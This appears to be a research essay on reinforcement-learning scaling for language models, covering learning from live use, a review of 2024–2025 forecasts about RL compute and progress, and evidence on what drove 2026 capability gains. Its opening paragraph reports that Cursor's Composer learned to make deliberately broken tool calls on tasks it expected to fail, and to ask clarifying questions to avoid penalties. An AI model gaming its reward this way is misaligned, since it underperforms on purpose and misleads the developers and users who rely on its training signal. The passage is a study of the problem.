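Live training gives a model new opportunities for reward hacking. Cursor originally discarded any attempt in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a faulty command to read a file. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and the model has a 20% chance of success. A real attempt then has an expected score of −0.6, while a broken call effectively scores 0. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, until Cursor began counting them as failures. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written.

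Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in live use, because real users notice when their work isn't getting done. This holds for broken tool calls, but less so for a hidden security flaw, which a user may not discover until long after the model has been rewarded.

Delays in feedback also limit how often a model can learn. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, and a five-hour cycle allows about 1,750 updates a year. If results took three months, a developer that waited for the current model's results before updating it could make only four updates a year. Cursor expects feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, since users will judge a finished piece of work. Silver and Sutton accept that experience in the physical world takes time, and give drug trials as an example.

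Real work is also hard to repeat. A developer can have a model attempt a coding problem 16 times and compare the results, but a company can't fight the same court case 16 times. Dwarkesh Podcast suggests that models might build simulations of the work they see and practise in those, which it calls "dreaming". This is speculative and would use a lot of extra compute.

Repeated updates may damage older skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Sutton calls it "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, but he has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. Kleine Buening and colleagues saw little damage, although their smallest model's score on hard maths and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. They ran one round of training on 14,000 conversations, which is a much easier test than thousands of updates in a row. Cursor's regression tests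 help catch lost skills, but only the skills they measure.

Privacy may be the hardest problem to solve with better training methods. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that developers usually can't access the environments in which customers use their models. The most valuable lessons are often about how a particular organisation works, which is the information it would least want a shared model to learn. Training separate weights for each customer would keep their information apart, but each version would learn from far less data.

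### How much could it add to the runway?

The volume of data is large enough to matter. If Cursor collects 3 billion tokens per cycle, each cycle yields about as many as Xiaomi's models generated in one RL step. At five hours per cycle, Cursor would need about 140 days to collect the 2 trillion tokens that Epoch AI estimated for DeepSeek-R1's RL.

A large developer generates many more tokens for users than for RL. The hypothetical company from earlier sections uses 30% of its compute to serve users and 3.5% on RL for final runs. If generating attempts takes 44% of that RL compute, as it did at Xiaomi, it takes about 1.5% of the company's total compute. The company would then generate about 20 times as many tokens for users as for RL, assuming each token takes the same amount of compute.

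Only some of those tokens come with a usable signal, and estimates of the share vary widely. *WildFeedback* (2024) found feedback in 12.8% of multi-turn WildChat conversations and in about 6% of individual messages. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) used a different method and found it in 48.5% of the first 1,000 such conversations. The estimates may differ partly because feedback is hard to detect. Liu and colleagues checked an AI classifier against complete hand-labelled conversations. The classifier found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

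If between 6% and 48% of served tokens are usable, the company has 1.2 to 10 times as many tokens from live use as from ordinary RL. It still has to pay for the updates, which took 43.5% of Xiaomi's RL budget, but not for writing and grading the attempts. If at least 12% of served tokens are usable, the same budget could cover up to 2.3 times as many attempts, equal to about seven months of RL growth at fourfold a year. At 6%, it could cover about 1.7 times as many, equal to about four and a half months of growth.

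This assumes that a model learns as much from a live attempt as from one in a built environment. If it learns half as much, the 2.3-fold gain shrinks to 1.15-fold, worth about a month. That could easily happen, since many requests are too easy for the model to learn anything from and few come with a second attempt for comparison. Once a company uses all its live data, the supply can grow only as fast as usage, so learning from use can't bring back tenfold growth every four months.

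Learning from use could matter more in fields where developers have few tasks to train on and skills from maths and code transfer poorly. Live use might provide the missing tasks and scores, but we can't tell from Cursor's results whether it would, because coding already had plenty of both.

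## What was predicted in 2024 and 2025, and what happened?

Most of the well-known predictions about RL scaling were made between December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3, and November 2025. Developers mostly predicted that the fast gains would continue, while outsiders tried to work out when they would end. Enough time has passed to check many of the predictions, at least roughly.

OpenAI's researchers made their predictions in posts around the o3 announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *o3, Oh My*. Dario Amodei made his in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, the January 2025 essay quoted earlier. The outsiders include Josh You, Greenblatt and Ord, all introduced earlier, and Jurkovic (2025), who asked in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* what would happen if METR's trend continued to 2030. One commenter replied that RL had probably sped up the trend only temporarily.

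The first four rows of the table are about compute or money, and the rest are about progress.

| Who | When | Claim | What would test it | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | January 2025 | RL spending will rise to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars | Cost of RL for leading models | Hundreds of millions is plausible for the largest models |
| Josh You | May 2025 | Growth in RL compute could slow to about fourfold a year within a year or so | RL compute of new models | Almost certainly slowed, exact rate unknown |
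| Josh You | Autumn 2025 | No new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027 | Size of the largest runs | Probably right |
| Ord | November 2025 | Cheap RL scaling ends after another 10 or 100 times | Cost of the next tenfold increase | Probably right |
| Brown and Wei, OpenAI | December 2024 | Progress continues at the pace of o1 to o3 | Time until the ECI rises as much again | Too fast for 2025, about right for early 2026 |
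| Mowshowitz | December 2024 | The next such jump takes substantially longer | The same | Right |
| Amodei | January 2025 | Soon, far fewer companies will be able to make good reasoning models | Number of companies close to the frontier | Wrong so far |
| Josh You | May 2025 | Progress may slow after RL compute growth does | Yearly rise in the ECI | No slowdown yet |
| Jurkovic | August 2025 | Time horizons will stay closer to the recent fast trend than to the older one | METR's measurements | Right up to May 2026 |
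| A reply to Jurkovic | 2025 | If the RL speed-up stops soon, it will have moved the trend forward by less than a year | Lead over the old trend | The trend stayed fast for too long |
| Greenblatt | September 2025 | Better RL environments won't push progress above trend | Progress compared with the trend | Progress beat the trend, but the cause is unclear |

### What OpenAI's researchers could see

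When OpenAI announced o3, researcher Noam Brown noted that the company had announced o1 only three months before. "We have every reason to believe this trajectory will continue," he wrote. Jason Wei contrasted the three-month gap with pretraining, which had produced a new model every one or two years. Nat McAleese attributed o3's improvement to scaling RL further.

These researchers had seen o3's results, while the public couldn't use the model until April 2025. That was an advantage because outsiders had been expecting slower progress. Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, had given a median forecast of 25% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, but OpenAI reported that score for o3 at the end of 2024. Josh You thought it very likely that o3 was not at the ceiling in either scale or capabilities, because the insiders were confident and knew what the next models looked like.

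But seeing the next model reveals little about the third or fourth one after it. The researchers were also promoting their employer's new product, so they had a reason to emphasise the most exciting interpretation.

The three-month gap between the announcements of o1 and o3 was also misleading. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher known as Davidad pointed out that OpenAI delayed announcing o1 for safety testing but announced o3 before that testing. Mowshowitz put the real gap at four to five months. OpenAI had also reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023, so its first one took much longer than its second.

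The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a rough test of whether the trajectory continued. In Epoch AI's data, o1 scores 142.7 and o3 scores 147.1, a gain of 4.4 points in the 120 days between their releases. GPT-5 added only 2.9 points in August 2025, and the next gain of 4.4 points or more came in November, seven months after o3, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Another gain of at least that size came three and a half months later, with GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. An error of one point in a score can move these dates by almost a month, but the slower pace after o3 is fairly clear.

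Mowshowitz had predicted this slowdown when o3 was announced. OpenAI had spent more than $1,000 on a single task to get some of o3's best results, and few tasks are worth spending ten times more on. He therefore expected the next comparable jump to take substantially longer, unless o3 itself sped up AI research. The prediction covered only one jump, so the faster progress of 2026 doesn't contradict it.

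Wei was right that models would arrive more often than under pretraining. Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 reasoning models set a record on the index, or about one every eight weeks. Many of the improvements were small, though. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, well within the margin of error.

### What Amodei got right and wrong

Amodei wrote the January 2025 essay to defend US restrictions on exporting AI chips to China. DeepSeek had just released R1, which was about as good as o1 and cheap to train, and some people concluded the restrictions had failed. Amodei replied that R1 was cheap because RL was "very early on the scaling curve", and that companies would soon need far more chips.

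The forecast supported Amodei's case for the restrictions, and Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but neither fact makes the forecast wrong. Unlike outsiders, Amodei knew what Anthropic was spending on RL and what it planned to spend. Josh You thought Amodei was presumably guessing other companies' spending from Anthropic's data.

Amodei's claim that about $1 million of RL could bring "huge gains" fits the index well. R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3, scores 133.1, and R1 scores 139.7, a gain of 6.6 points. Non-reasoning models gained less than that in a typical year. Each score is uncertain by a few points, but the gain was clearly large for the cost.

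The forecast of how much companies would spend is harder to check because Amodei didn't specify which costs to count. At the prices and speeds assumed earlier, a model that uses 10²⁶ FLOP, half of it for RL, costs about $330 million to train, including $220 million for RL. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in total, so RL for a typical one probably cost tens of millions of dollars or the low hundreds of millions. If Nesov's figure of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5 is right, the same assumptions give about $660 million for RL. The forecast of "billions" would be right only for a larger run than any of these, or for a total that includes experiments and training tasks.

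Amodei also predicted that several companies would be able to make good reasoning models only during the cheap early phase, which would soon end. That prediction has not come true. By early August 2026, eight companies, three of them Chinese, had models that beat the best model of November 2025. The best Chinese model then on the index, Moonshot's Kimi K3, scored 157.3 in July, about five points below Fable 5. The leading models had passed that score in March, so K3 was roughly four months behind. R1 had been only three points below o1, so the gap had grown, but by far less than Amodei's forecast suggested.

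The essay's most ambitious forecast was that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. The forecast still has a year to come true.

### The compute forecasts held up well

No leading developer has published its RL compute figures, but growth in RL compute must have slowed, as Josh You warned in his forecast. A developer that started at 6 × 10²² FLOP in January 2025, the lower of the two starting levels discussed earlier, and increased RL compute tenfold every four months would have needed about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a single model by November 2026. At the prices used above, that would cost more than $80 billion, or about twice what Anthropic would spend on all its compute in a year at its third-quarter rate.

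It is less clear when growth slowed and whether it settled at fourfold a year. Most of Anthropic's models used so little compute that the slowdown may have come before the catch-up point. You's explanation could therefore be wrong for some developers even though the forecast was right.

In autumn 2025, when Transformer asked about the future of pretraining, You made another compute forecast, expecting no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. A run of that size would have needed at least 200,000 chips, and probably more, when OpenAI had about 500,000. OpenAI also needed its chips for experiments and for serving users, so You said that tying up around half of them for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible".

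That date fits Nesov's guesses for Anthropic, under which its first model above 10²⁷ FLOP would start pretraining in January 2027. Other companies could have trained a larger model without announcing it. In 2025 some people thought xAI had already reached 10²⁷ FLOP, but other estimates were closer to 10²⁶.

Ord predicted that further scaling would be expensive, and this also seems to have been right. Ten times more RL would now cost about $2 billion extra, which is a lot of money even though a leading developer can afford it.

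### Progress did not slow down

According to Epoch AI, the frontier on the ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A straight line through the 13 records reaches about 168 on 9 November 2026, when Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 scored 174, about five months ahead of that line.

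We can compare this with the slowdown that a pessimistic reader might have expected from You's forecast. Such a reader might assume that 6 of the 14 points a year come from whatever was improving non-reasoning models, and the other 8 from growth in RL compute. When that growth falls to a fifth of its early pace, it contributes 1.6 points instead of 8, and the total drops to 7.6 points a year. The table starts from GPT-5.2 Pro, which held the record in December 2025, around the central date in You's forecast.

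| Scenario | ECI frontier on 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Progress slows to 7.6 points a year | 162 |
| Progress continues at 14 points a year | 168 |
| Actual score of Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

Delaying the slowdown to late April 2026 raises the first figure only to 166. Josh You never made a forecast this specific, writing only that progress "may slow down" and suggesting that better data and algorithms might prevent it. A forecast worded that way can hardly turn out wrong, but anyone who expected fast progress to end when fast RL scaling did would have been badly wrong about 2026.

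The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Scores can change by a few points between versions of the index (GPT-5 nano has 138.8 in one and 141.1 in another), so a comparison between the August data and a November score is rough. The 90% interval around Fable 5's June score runs from 159 to 166. Even so, Fable 5.2's score would have to be several points too high for the model to be on the old trend, and about 12 points too high for it to match the slowdown scenario.

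The difference between 14 and 6 points a year doesn't isolate the effect of RL either. The two groups of record-setting models come mostly from different periods, since the last non-reasoning model to set a record in the data was GPT-4.5, in February 2025. By then, developers had moved much of their effort to reasoning models. GPT-4.5, a very large model, scored 137.6, only a point above the much smaller o1-mini.

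Ord expected scaling RL by a further 10 or 100 times to bring perhaps "another jump or two in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5". On the index, o3 scored 4.4 points above o1, and GPT-5 scored 2.9 points above o3. Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, which equals five to eight jumps of those sizes. If each jump had required ten times as much RL, developers would have needed at least 100,000 times as much RL as GPT-5 got. They can't have used that much, so RL scaling at the old rate of return did not produce most of the gain.

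That result is compatible with Ord's claim about RL scaling, but harder to reconcile with his broader worry that AI developers might be losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. Ord expected further gains from RL scaling to come mainly from longer thinking, which would make models more expensive to use. Anthropic charges less per token for Fable 5.2 than for its predecessor, but that doesn't show whether the model needs more tokens for each task.

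### Time horizons

Jurkovic compared two trends in METR's time horizons, which had doubled every seven months since 2019 but every four months since 2024. At the slower rate, models would complete software tasks that take a person a month by the end of 2029, and at the faster rate by the end of 2027. Jurkovic's best guess was that future models would stay closer to the faster trend.

Greenblatt's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* appeared three weeks later and was more cautious. It projected that AI would complete month-long tasks in about three years, provided the tasks were self-contained and easy to check. If a working month is 167 hours, GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would have to double 6.2 times, or once every 5.8 months.

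The table shows what each rate implies, starting from GPT-5 in August 2025.

| | Doubling every 7 months | Every 5.8 months | Every 4 months | METR's finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 3.2 hours | 3.5 hours | 4.2 hours | 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| May 2026 | 5.6 hours | 6.7 hours | 10.9 hours | Best models near or beyond the test's 16-hour limit |

The November figure is too imprecise to distinguish between the forecasts, because its 95% interval runs from under two hours to more than 20. The more useful May figure, 16 hours, is seven times GPT-5's horizon, which implies a doubling about every three months. The estimates for single models are still rough, but they fit Jurkovic's faster trend much better than the slower one.

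The index supports the same conclusion. If a 5-point gain corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon, 14 points a year means a doubling about every four months, and 6 points a year means one every ten months. This is only partial confirmation because both measures rely heavily on tasks that a computer can score.

The final part of Jurkovic's forecast may be impossible to score properly. METR warns that the effects of a months-long time horizon are hard to predict, and that different reasonable choices of tasks could produce quite different trends. Its existing tasks are all self-contained, while most jobs that take people months require working with others, so a model might pass a month-long software test at the end of 2027 and still be unable to do a month of an engineer's job.

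### A temporary boost?

The reply to Jurkovic argued that growth in time horizons had probably sped up because RL compute was rapidly catching up with pretraining compute. If that effect stopped soon, time horizons would go back to growing at the old rate, less than a year ahead of where they would otherwise have been.

A trend that doubles every four months would take 16 months to get a year ahead of the old trend, which doubled every seven months. Each month, the fast trend completes a quarter of a doubling and the old trend a seventh. The difference, 0.107 doublings, would have taken the old trend three quarters of a month, so the lead grows by that much each month. Counting from the first reasoning models in September 2024, the 16 months ended in January 2026.

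METR's results suggest that horizons were still growing quickly in May 2026, four months after that date. By then the lead would have been about 15 months. The reply was conditional on the speed-up stopping soon, so it wasn't exactly wrong. RL's contribution may even have faded when predicted, while something else kept the trend going. But the lead is now too large for the speed-up to count as a small, temporary boost.

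Greenblatt was responding to people who expected AI progress to accelerate suddenly once developers obtained good RL environments. He replied that steady trends result from many separate advances, each of which looks exceptional to the people working on it, and that better environments were already part of the trend. He counted perhaps two breakthroughs in 20 years that were large enough to break the trend: deep learning at scale and, maybe, large-scale generative pretraining.

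Progress was faster than the trend Greenblatt expected. This doesn't refute the argument about environments, because we don't know how much of the extra progress came from them. It does show the limits of the broader reasoning, because although most exciting advances don't noticeably change the trend, the trend can change, and a forecaster who discounts every reason for a change will notice it late.

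### Epoch AI's test of four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight types of curve, from a straight line to a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date, to each of four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well the curve predicted later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. This method is stricter than looking at a chart and picking the point where a line bends, which makes it easy to find an acceleration that isn't there.

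The researchers also prepared the data in four ways. In one, they filled in the values between record-setting models with straight lines, because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same each time.

| Measure | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|
| ECI | Yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | Yes |
| An index of several maths benchmarks | Yes |
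| An index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks | No sign of it |

For the first three, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the non-reasoning models. A purely temporary boost would have produced the jump but not the steeper line. Epoch AI published this test in April 2026, so it can't show whether the steeper line continued after that. Several accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

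WeirdML V2 is the exception, with no acceleration detected. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL hasn't emphasized working under such limits. If so, the acceleration may be strongest where developers have focused their training, as we'd expect if skills transfer poorly. But the benchmark also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

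The three measures on which progress sped up focus on maths and programming, where RL has the most verifiable rewards. Epoch AI warns that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. It also can't separate the effect of RL from the effects of other changes from the same few months, including longer chains of thought. The test is good evidence that progress on these measures accelerated, but much weaker evidence that scaling RL compute caused the acceleration.

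### Is RL near a ceiling?

*AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, September 2026) is an interview with John Schulman of Thinking Machines, Beren Millidge of Zyphra and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, under the headline "We're nowhere near the ceiling." All three work for AI companies, so they have some incentive to be optimistic, but they are also more closely involved in training models than most sceptics are.

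Patel asked for the most likely technical reason that superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036. Millidge suggested that models might become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or RL environment without becoming good at real work, but thought this unlikely because RL already generalises to some extent. Schulman said that a new model amazes people and then starts to feel dumb after a month or so, and that this cycle might repeat more often than expected. A model can write far more code than a person without making a researcher 100 times as productive, because its poor judgement or inability to check its own work still holds the researcher back.

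Hong's test is consistent with Schulman's cycle. Even the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Test scores can keep rising quickly while the most important weaknesses improve slowly.

O'Neill suggested instead that today's combination of transformers and RL may be far from the best learning system a chip could run. If so, progress within that approach could continue for some time without leading to the explosive growth many people expect from automated AI research.

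Patel had been more sceptical in December 2025. Developers were paying to train specific professional skills into their models, such as making PowerPoint slides, and *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) argued that this would be unnecessary if models were about to generalise well or learn on the job. An automated AI researcher doesn't need to make slides, but a company whose customers want slides has a good reason to train that skill anyway. Patel acknowledged that teaching it once during training may also be cheaper than having every copy of the model learn it separately. This spending is therefore weak evidence about what developers expect from RL.

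Ord is sceptical partly because RL provides little information per token. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, he calculates that a 10,000-token attempt with a single pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit of information, or 0.0001 bits per token. Longer tasks provide even less per token. METR allowed o3 about 16 million tokens for each task in one of its test suites. If an RL attempt used that many and still got one score, each token would provide less than a thousandth as much information as in the 10,000-token case.

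Ord's calculation hasn't been a good guide to when progress would slow. Taken alone, it implied that progress would slow as tasks got longer, but time horizons grew at least as fast in early 2026 as before. Developers may have found ways to get more from each attempt, or the improvement may have come from elsewhere. One useful bit of information can also be worth more than thousands of bits about which word comes next on an ordinary web page.

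### What does "early" mean?

The people who see no ceiling and the people who stress logarithmic returns disagree less than they seem to, because a logarithmic curve keeps rising as long as someone pays for the next tenfold increase. Amodei described the returns to training in the same way, with a made-up example in which a $1 million model solves 20% of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.

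On a curve like that, each tenfold increase in RL brings the same gain, so "early" can only mean that the next tenfold increase is still cheap. In January 2025, going from $1 million to $10 million of RL cost $9 million. If the whole gain from o1 to o3 came from RL, a tenfold increase is worth about 4.4 points on the ECI, so each point cost about $2 million. At that rate, the next tenfold increase for a model that already uses $220 million of RL would cost about $450 million per point.

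That is more than 200 times as expensive, but only about four days of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. The tenfold increase after that would cost around $4.5 billion per point, or about six weeks of compute spending. In dollars, RL was at a very early stage in January 2025 but no longer is. Developers can probably afford one more tenfold increase fairly comfortably, and a second only with great difficulty unless their budgets keep growing.

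If returns follow an S-shaped curve instead, as they did in the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, "early" means that most of the possible gains are still ahead. Outsiders don't know where leading models are on that curve. Researchers inside the companies can see more of their own curves, which is a reason to give some weight to their optimism, but even they can't observe a ceiling beyond their largest run.

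Better methods also reduce the compute needed for each point. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that better algorithms were making training about four times as efficient each year. If that applied to RL, and RL compute also grew fourfold a year, effective RL compute would grow 16-fold a year, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. At 4.4 points per order of magnitude, that would add about 5 points a year to the index. The frontier rose by about 19 points in the 11 months before Fable 5.2's release, so either RL's returns have improved a great deal since o3 or most of the progress came from something else.

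## What drove the gains of 2026?

Fast progress in 2026 is evidence for a long period of further RL gains only if RL caused it. If most of the progress came from better pretraining, the analysts who expected RL gains to fade could still have been right, because gains from pretraining could have hidden the slowdown. If the main cause was AI speeding up research, the past record of RL and pretraining is a poor guide to the next few years.

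For a long time outsiders had little evidence of what drove the gains, because developers kept their pretraining losses secret. OpenAI and Anthropic then published theirs within two weeks of each other, while arguing over whether companies should limit training by loss.

### Three flat years, then a steep fall

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. For each token in a held-out text, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

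log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

GPT-4o, at 0.904, typically gives the right token a probability of about 40%. GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.761 in November 2026, gives it about 47%.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Loss then changed little for almost three years, with the much larger GPT-4.5 as the main exception. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that the loss of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, was still close to GPT-4's. Yet GPT-5.2 scores 27 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to Epoch AI's data. OpenAI must have got nearly all of that gain from what it did after pretraining.

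Loss then fell quickly, starting with GPT-5.3 in early 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

The factor of seven is rough. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR gets a factor between four and ten, depending on how it fits the trend. The earlier rate also averages a large drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with almost no change afterward. But any sensible fit to these numbers would show a sharp change in 2026.

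According to Don't Worry About the Vase, Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and OpenAI admits that its held-out dataset is small.

One possible problem is that OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits the same text into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the text equally well will have a loss per token about 5% higher. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, GPT-4o's 0.904 would be about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale, and part of the flat stretch would be due to the change of tokenizer. The fall in 2026 would still be real, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

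The dataset also comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so training on more code could lower this loss without making a base model much better at law or biology. And if earlier OpenAI models wrote some of the held-out code, a base model trained on their output might predict that code unusually well.

Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, which makes a pure artefact less likely, though METR finds the change less clear than at OpenAI. Techkoll reports that part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

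### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's losses to show what they leave out. The table combines figures from 机器之心 and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). AECI is Anthropic's version of the ECI, and its scores are not interchangeable with Epoch AI's. Each company measured loss on its own code, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses can't be compared.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
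|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

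GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit based on loss alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Scores also rose by 10.5 points across the three Claude Sonnet models, at equal loss.

These comparisons hold the quality of the base model roughly constant, so they measure the combined effect of everything done afterwards, including more RL compute, better RL methods, better tasks, fine-tuning and longer thinking. When Ord compared Claude 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, longer thinking accounted for 63–92% of the improvement. Most of the 7.6 points between these two models may therefore depend on using more tokens per answer. We can't tell from the comparison how many points another tenfold increase in RL compute would add.

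It also can't show that pretraining is unimportant. In the chess experiments described earlier, more pretraining increased the gain from each tenfold increase in RL, so the RL that turned GPT-4o into o1 might have achieved less with a worse base model and more with a better one.

Most of these equal-loss models date from 2024 and early 2025, when nobody doubted that RL was producing large gains. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are better evidence about 2026. Between June and August, AECI rose by 4.7 points while loss fell by only 0.002. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5, AECI had risen by about one point for every 0.001 fall in loss. Even if pretraining caused all of that earlier gain, a fall of 0.002 would explain only about two points at the same rate, leaving more than half of the 4.7 points to other causes.

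Gains from RL and related methods had probably not run out by mid-2026, at least at Anthropic. Anthropic's internal model from August scored 175.8 with a loss of 0.238, and Fable 5.2 later scored 179.4 with nearly the same loss, 0.237. Work after pretraining therefore seems to have added 3 or 4 points, although Anthropic may have tested the August model before finishing its training.

### Did pretraining take over from RL?

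OpenAI's base models hardly improved while the company was scaling RL fastest, then improved sharply around the time when RL compute was expected to catch up with pretraining compute. This timing fits Bob McGrew's remark about pretraining "waiting for reasoning to catch up."

There is also an ordinary explanation for the sudden fall in loss. *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described its new base model of around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming together at once. On this view, OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied the accumulated research and then used a stock of computing power that had grown far beyond what its earlier runs needed. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but considers it the null hypothesis.

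If gw is right, much of the sudden fall in loss came from OpenAI catching up by applying two years of stored-up research. It can do that only once, so we shouldn't expect loss to keep falling at 0.156 a year. OpenAI could still make further large gains by pretraining bigger models, but each would cost more than the last.

However, if better pretraining had suddenly become the main source of progress, capability should have started rising faster too, and METR found no matching break in the ECI or in its own capability index. In the table, loss fell by 0.028 from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, and AECI rose by 10 points. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.141, which would be worth 50 points at the same rate, but AECI rose by 27.

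Techkoll describes a possible explanation from METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich. Models differ both in the quality of their base model and in how well they use extra output tokens. Pretraining loss reflects only base model quality, since a chain of thought doesn't lower it. Both capability indices also reflect token use, since they let models use tokens flexibly. If OpenAI mainly improved its models' use of tokens until early 2026 and mainly improved its base models afterwards, capability could rise steadily while loss fell in a sudden step.

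This is a hypothesis from a research note that METR says has had less review than its usual reports. If correct, it would reconcile two facts that seem to conflict. It would also mean that RL's contribution at OpenAI shrank in 2026, as forecasters of a slowdown expected, while pretraining made up the difference.

Alternatively, RL could have remained the main source of progress throughout, if reductions in loss now improve capability less than they used to, or if OpenAI's code dataset exaggerates how much its base models improved. OpenAI's mathematics results don't help us choose between these explanations, because Pachocki associates them with a model whose loss was about 0.76, but mathematics is also where RL has the most verifiable rewards.

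### Did AI speed up the research?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure this. METR had unusually deep access to the company and, according to AP (2026), found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed most of the speed-up to help from AI.

Outsiders can't easily check that attribution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to combine it. The doubling is more credible than the explanation for it, because Anthropic's AECI scores, which are public, also rose quickly.

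But even the doubling in the pace of progress depends on how one draws the trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways. Mythos, Anthropic's larger model family, seemed to bring a jump in capability. With that jump included, progress afterwards was about 1.6 times as fast as before, rather than twice as fast. dprkay's best guess is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and became twice as fast only recently. All of these charts use noisy scores for a few models.

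The timing makes it less likely that AI assistance was the main cause. Anthropic's public scores began to rise faster in late 2025. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, but under 1% in February. Claude could have saved researchers a lot of time before February without leading projects, for instance by writing code, but it is hard to believe that this help was enough to double the pace in 2025.

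New methods also take time to reach a finished model. dprkay guesses that improvements in pretraining algorithms take three to six months longer to show up than improvements in post-training. So AI-led research in the summer of 2026 might have helped Anthropic's internal November model, but it came too late for Mythos Preview, which already had a loss of 0.250 in April.

Nor does Anthropic need AI assistance to explain a faster pace. In the formula by Ryan Greenblatt that Tadepalli used, software progress rises with R&D compute to the power of 0.45. If that compute grows fourfold in a year and labour stays the same,

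4^0.45 = 1.87

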